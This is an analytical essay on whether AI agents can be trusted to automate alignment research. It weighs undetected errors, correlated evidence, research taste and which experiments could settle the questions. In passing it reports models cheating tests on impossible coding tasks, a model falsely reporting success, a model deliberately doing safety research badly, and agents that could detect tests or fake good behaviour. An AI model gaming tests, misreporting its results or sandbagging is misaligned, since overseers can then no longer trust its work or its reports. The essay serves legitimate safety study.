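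In one imagined chain, each generation of agents helps study the next. Agent 0 supplies evidence that Agent 1 is not scheming, people release Agent 1, and it then supplies evidence about Agent 2. The assessment has to be calibrated at each step, so that about one in a hundred systems with an estimated 1% risk is actually dangerous. Researchers who find no way to make the next agent safe at least know they have failed, so Bowkis and colleagues worry more about research that looks convincing but is wrong.

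They expect such errors because the key tasks are hard to supervise, so agents that learn from human approval will learn human mistakes. Those tasks include judging what the proxies show about a real system, how the results fit together, and which research directions deserve more resources. Current models already mislead people on tasks that are easy to check. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. Testers could catch this because they knew the tasks were impossible.

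#### Why agents' errors may be harder to find

Human research is full of errors too, so the argument depends on whether agents' errors are harder to catch. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to think they are.

One question is how training pressures an agent to satisfy its reviewers. Suppose the agent's research contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They find 50 in total. If training removes exactly those, 5 obvious and 45 subtle errors remain, and equally skilled reviewers will find only 9 of them. The research then seems to have improved by 82%, but the number of errors the reviewers miss has fallen by only 18%, from 50 to 41.

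Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. An agent might name the file for a scheming test "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that it was in a test. A careful reviewer could catch that. But models can recognize who wrote a text from very faint clues, and they might detect a test from clues that no reviewer would check.

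The amount of research is another reason. A larger body of evidence has more hidden connections, and people in a hurry are worse at finding them. Agents' results are also more likely to be wrong together, because agents share training data and methods, and often run on the same model. Finally, a way of aligning very capable systems may depend on arguments or concepts that people can't follow, and then even careful checking won't reveal a mistake.

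These reasons are plausible, but nobody has shown that agents' alignment research contains more undetected errors than people's after the same amount of review. Measuring that would require a way to find the errors that review missed.

#### Ten studies and one assumption

A body of research can also mislead people even when every study in it is sound. Suppose the odds that a new model is safe start at even, and each of ten studies doubles them. If the studies are independent, the odds rise to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, which leaves about a 0.1% chance that the model is dangerous. If all ten depend entirely on the same assumption, the last nine add nothing, so the odds are only 2 to 1 and the chance of danger is 33%.

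Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the same theory of how a model's character forms. Real cases will mostly lie between the two extremes, since researchers may think a shared assumption is probably right. Let c be the chance that it is wrong, and suppose that in that case a dangerous model would get the same good results as a safe one. After ten good results, the odds of safety are

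1 / (c + (1 − c) / 1,024)

| Chance that the shared assumption is wrong | Odds of safety after ten studies | Limit, however many such studies there are |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 to 1 | None |
| 1% | 91 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 10% | 9.9 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 50% | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

If there is even a 10% chance that the assumption is wrong, a thousand more studies that rely on it would barely change the odds, but one study that doesn't would double them to about 20 to 1. Once agents can produce familiar kinds of studies with almost no effort, researchers would do better to look for evidence that could be wrong for a different reason.

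The shared assumptions are hard to find because they can come from the agents, from biases common to human reviewers, or from methods that the whole field uses. Comparing studies two at a time won't always reveal them. If someone tosses two fair coins and records each result and whether they match, any two of those three facts are independent, but together they determine the third. The connections between studies can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had assumed it couldn't would fail at once.

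Geneticists had a similar problem with neighboring variants that people inherit together. Safety engineers use a diagram called a Bayesian belief network to show how pieces of evidence depend on each other. It may help here, but it can include only the connections somebody has thought of. Using fewer studies would make the job simpler, but if an agent picks the most important ones, people have to trust the agent's choice.

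#### Learning from a wrong release

Bowkis and colleagues note that later work corrects mistakes less well in psychology than in physics, because hypotheses are harder to test, and that a field can become less reliable over time. Alignment has the further problem that the clearest test of an overall safety assessment is to release the system.

This is the strongest part of their argument, but it depends on how suddenly models become dangerous. If it happens gradually, smaller failures will give some warning, as when OpenAI noticed that a model was deliberately doing safety research badly. But if a model behaves well until it is capable enough to get away with something serious, there may be no small failure to learn from. Hubinger and his commenter disagree about much the same question.

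### Does research taste matter?

Wen and colleagues doubt that research taste will keep people in charge. They write that if taste means picking directions that turn out to work, it's debatable whether research needs taste or just enough different attempts. For example, an elegant statistical model of which labels are correct might do worse than training a model on its own predictions. Many of the specific ideas that Claude wrote for the agents in advance sounded principled but didn't work.

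The evidence that variety helps is mixed, though. Chen and colleagues found that their agents' scores kept improving while the range of their ideas stayed the same or narrowed slightly. Starting from an experienced researcher's idea didn't help. Agents seem to have needed only many attempts, not taste or variety, to fix faults with well-known remedies.

The agents used a modest kind of judgment in those attempts. Wen and colleagues compare the agents with evolutionary search, which generates variations on ideas and keeps or drops them according to their scores. If an idea fails because training became unstable, evolutionary search may abandon that whole line of work. An agent can read the training log, find the cause, change a setting and try again, so a good idea isn't dropped because of a fixable problem.

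A harder test gave a worse result. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report on agents that had to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the models had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best agents achieved 15% of that technique's gain after running experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The task had a clear score, so the agents should have done better if many attempts were always enough. But these are early results from a single successful technique, and the comparison doesn't count the human ideas that failed along the way.

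Sequent's founders emphasize the importance of taste. They argue that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that research depends on knowing which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. They think current models have much less of this knowledge than the best people, but that machines can acquire it. They plan to collect data on experts' decisions so that models can learn from them.

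The two sides are mostly talking about different kinds of work. More attempts can make up for poor choices only when the results can be scored, and there is no score for a definition of honesty. If taste becomes important, it will be in choosing what to measure and what to aim for, where taste is also hardest to test.

### Would weak supervision unlock the fuzzy work?

Wen and colleagues make the bolder claim that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision, the problem they gave their agents, would let agents start on problems that have no automatic score. If people gave an agent feedback on safety assessments and some of it was wrong, a method that brings out a strong model's full ability despite a weak teacher's mistakes should still work. Agents could find the method on tasks with known answers, and people could then use it to train agents on tasks without known answers.

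It is hard to know whether the method has worked. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure how well a skill carries over to a task that nobody can grade. Their example is training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. The agent might predict the results very well and still have the same blind spots as the tests. A small language model's mistakes may also be easier for a student to recognize than the mistakes people share.

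A more general hope is that the skills models learn from enough checkable tasks will carry over to fuzzy ones. Models write well, for example, even though good writing has no formula. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people are good at judging writing, so it was never hard to supervise. Models' success at writing is therefore weak evidence about tasks that people judge badly.

Carlsmith takes a middle position. He thinks agents that do checkable research could greatly help automate conceptual research. For instance, they could run thousands of trials of debate on questions whose answers the experimenters know. The trials would give people evidence about debate as a method of checking, even where they couldn't verify each answer.

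### What should people work on first?

Cotton-Barratt divides the aims of automated research into "winning" and "not losing". He thinks someone who could automate conceptual research well would have nearly won, because the resulting agents could work out how to do everything else and how much to trust it. Automating experiments, or the direct work of making a given model more aligned, mainly helps people avoid disaster for long enough to reach that point. A lucky developer might make one model entirely safe by direct work alone, but without better concepts it would be hard to be sure the same techniques would work on the next one.

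He would therefore leave automating experiments to AI companies and help agents with conceptual research by collecting examples for them to learn from, extracting more from existing work, and building benchmarks. He admits this is risky because an AI system good at conceptual research could also help develop dangerous technologies.

Hubinger wants companies to automate alignment research but doesn't want people to leave the hard problems for the agents. Automation will be gradual, so people will probably still be doing much of the research when those problems arrive. The agents have to be aligned too, which may require solving some of those problems first. People who haven't worked on a problem can't easily tell whether an agent is handling it well. And if companies are racing each other, there may not be time to solve everything at the end.

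So Hubinger would keep people closer to experiments than Cotton-Barratt would. Much of what he proposes, including model organisms and interpretability, is empirical work on questions without settled measures. An alignment researcher who followed his advice might keep their job title and tools but spend far less time improving scores on established measures.

### Will effort stay on whatever has a score?

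People also may not move to these questions in large numbers, because tasks with scores are easier to hand over, fund and finish. frmsaul points out that people can give such tasks even to an AI system they don't trust, because anyone can check the result. AI companies have plenty of benchmarks for making models more capable, and frmsaul wants the safety community to build more of its own, arguing that "if you can't measure it, you can't improve it".

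Building more benchmarks would move some people to designing measures, one of the questions above. But once a benchmark exists, it attracts further work to the part of the problem it covers, as Sun and colleagues' account of cheap tools would predict. Few people would be working on questions about aims, or about failures nobody has listed, even then.

Sequent's founders believe something like this has already happened. They think that most safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", nearly all of them empirical, and that researchers who join a company with other plans get drawn into urgent work. The founders have a motive to believe this because they compete with those companies for staff, and they give no count of projects to support it. They admit that their own organization could have the same problem.

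Funding for other kinds of work is still small by the standards of AI companies. Sequent aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to raise an initial $100–150 million. It doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, and its founders worry that Sequent may make things harder for them. If other organizations do the same, people who already have good judgment will work on the questions that most need it, and fewer newcomers will get the chance to develop it.

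### Experiments that could settle some of this

To test whether agents can do hard-to-supervise work, researchers need tasks that are hard to judge but have a known answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources. The first is tasks that only a specialist can easily judge, so non-specialists can supervise the agent while a specialist marks the result. The second is finished research projects, whose outcomes are known but which an agent can't have memorized if they ended after its training cutoff. Experimenters could give the agent the notes and code from halfway through a project, then compare what it does next with what people did.

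Bowkis and colleagues also make proposals about combining evidence. An agent could forecast sets of related events, which would show whether its forecasts reflect that the events are likely to happen together. Agents could also condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A different agent, given only those studies, would try to predict the conclusions of the original research. If it succeeded, people would have far less to read and fewer connections between results to work out.

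Wen and colleagues propose testing how well agents' methods generalize, using several kinds of data during the search and completely new data afterward. They also suggest asking agents how far a research direction would get with a given amount of computing power. The same runs could help settle the argument about taste if experienced researchers ranked the directions beforehand and agents then gave each one the same amount of computing power. If the researchers' favorites did no better than the rest, Wen and colleagues' doubts would look justified, at least for problems where results can be scored. Owen and Bye's test would be more informative if it covered many techniques instead of one.

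Hubinger's model organisms would test his fears. If training on long tasks repeatedly produced agents that faked good behavior, the commenter's confidence in a benign starting point would be hard to maintain. If researchers tried hard to produce such agents and couldn't, Hubinger's highest estimate should come down. Sequent's founders plan to look for obstacles as well as solutions, and say they chose to be independent partly because "we might need to yell".

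Bowkis and colleagues propose the most direct test for the dispute about undetected errors, and it could show either that their own side is too worried or that their opponents are too hopeful. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with the help of agents. Repeating this with different ways of reviewing would show which kinds of error people miss and how serious they are. It would work best if the second team didn't know how many errors there were, or whether a given paper had any.
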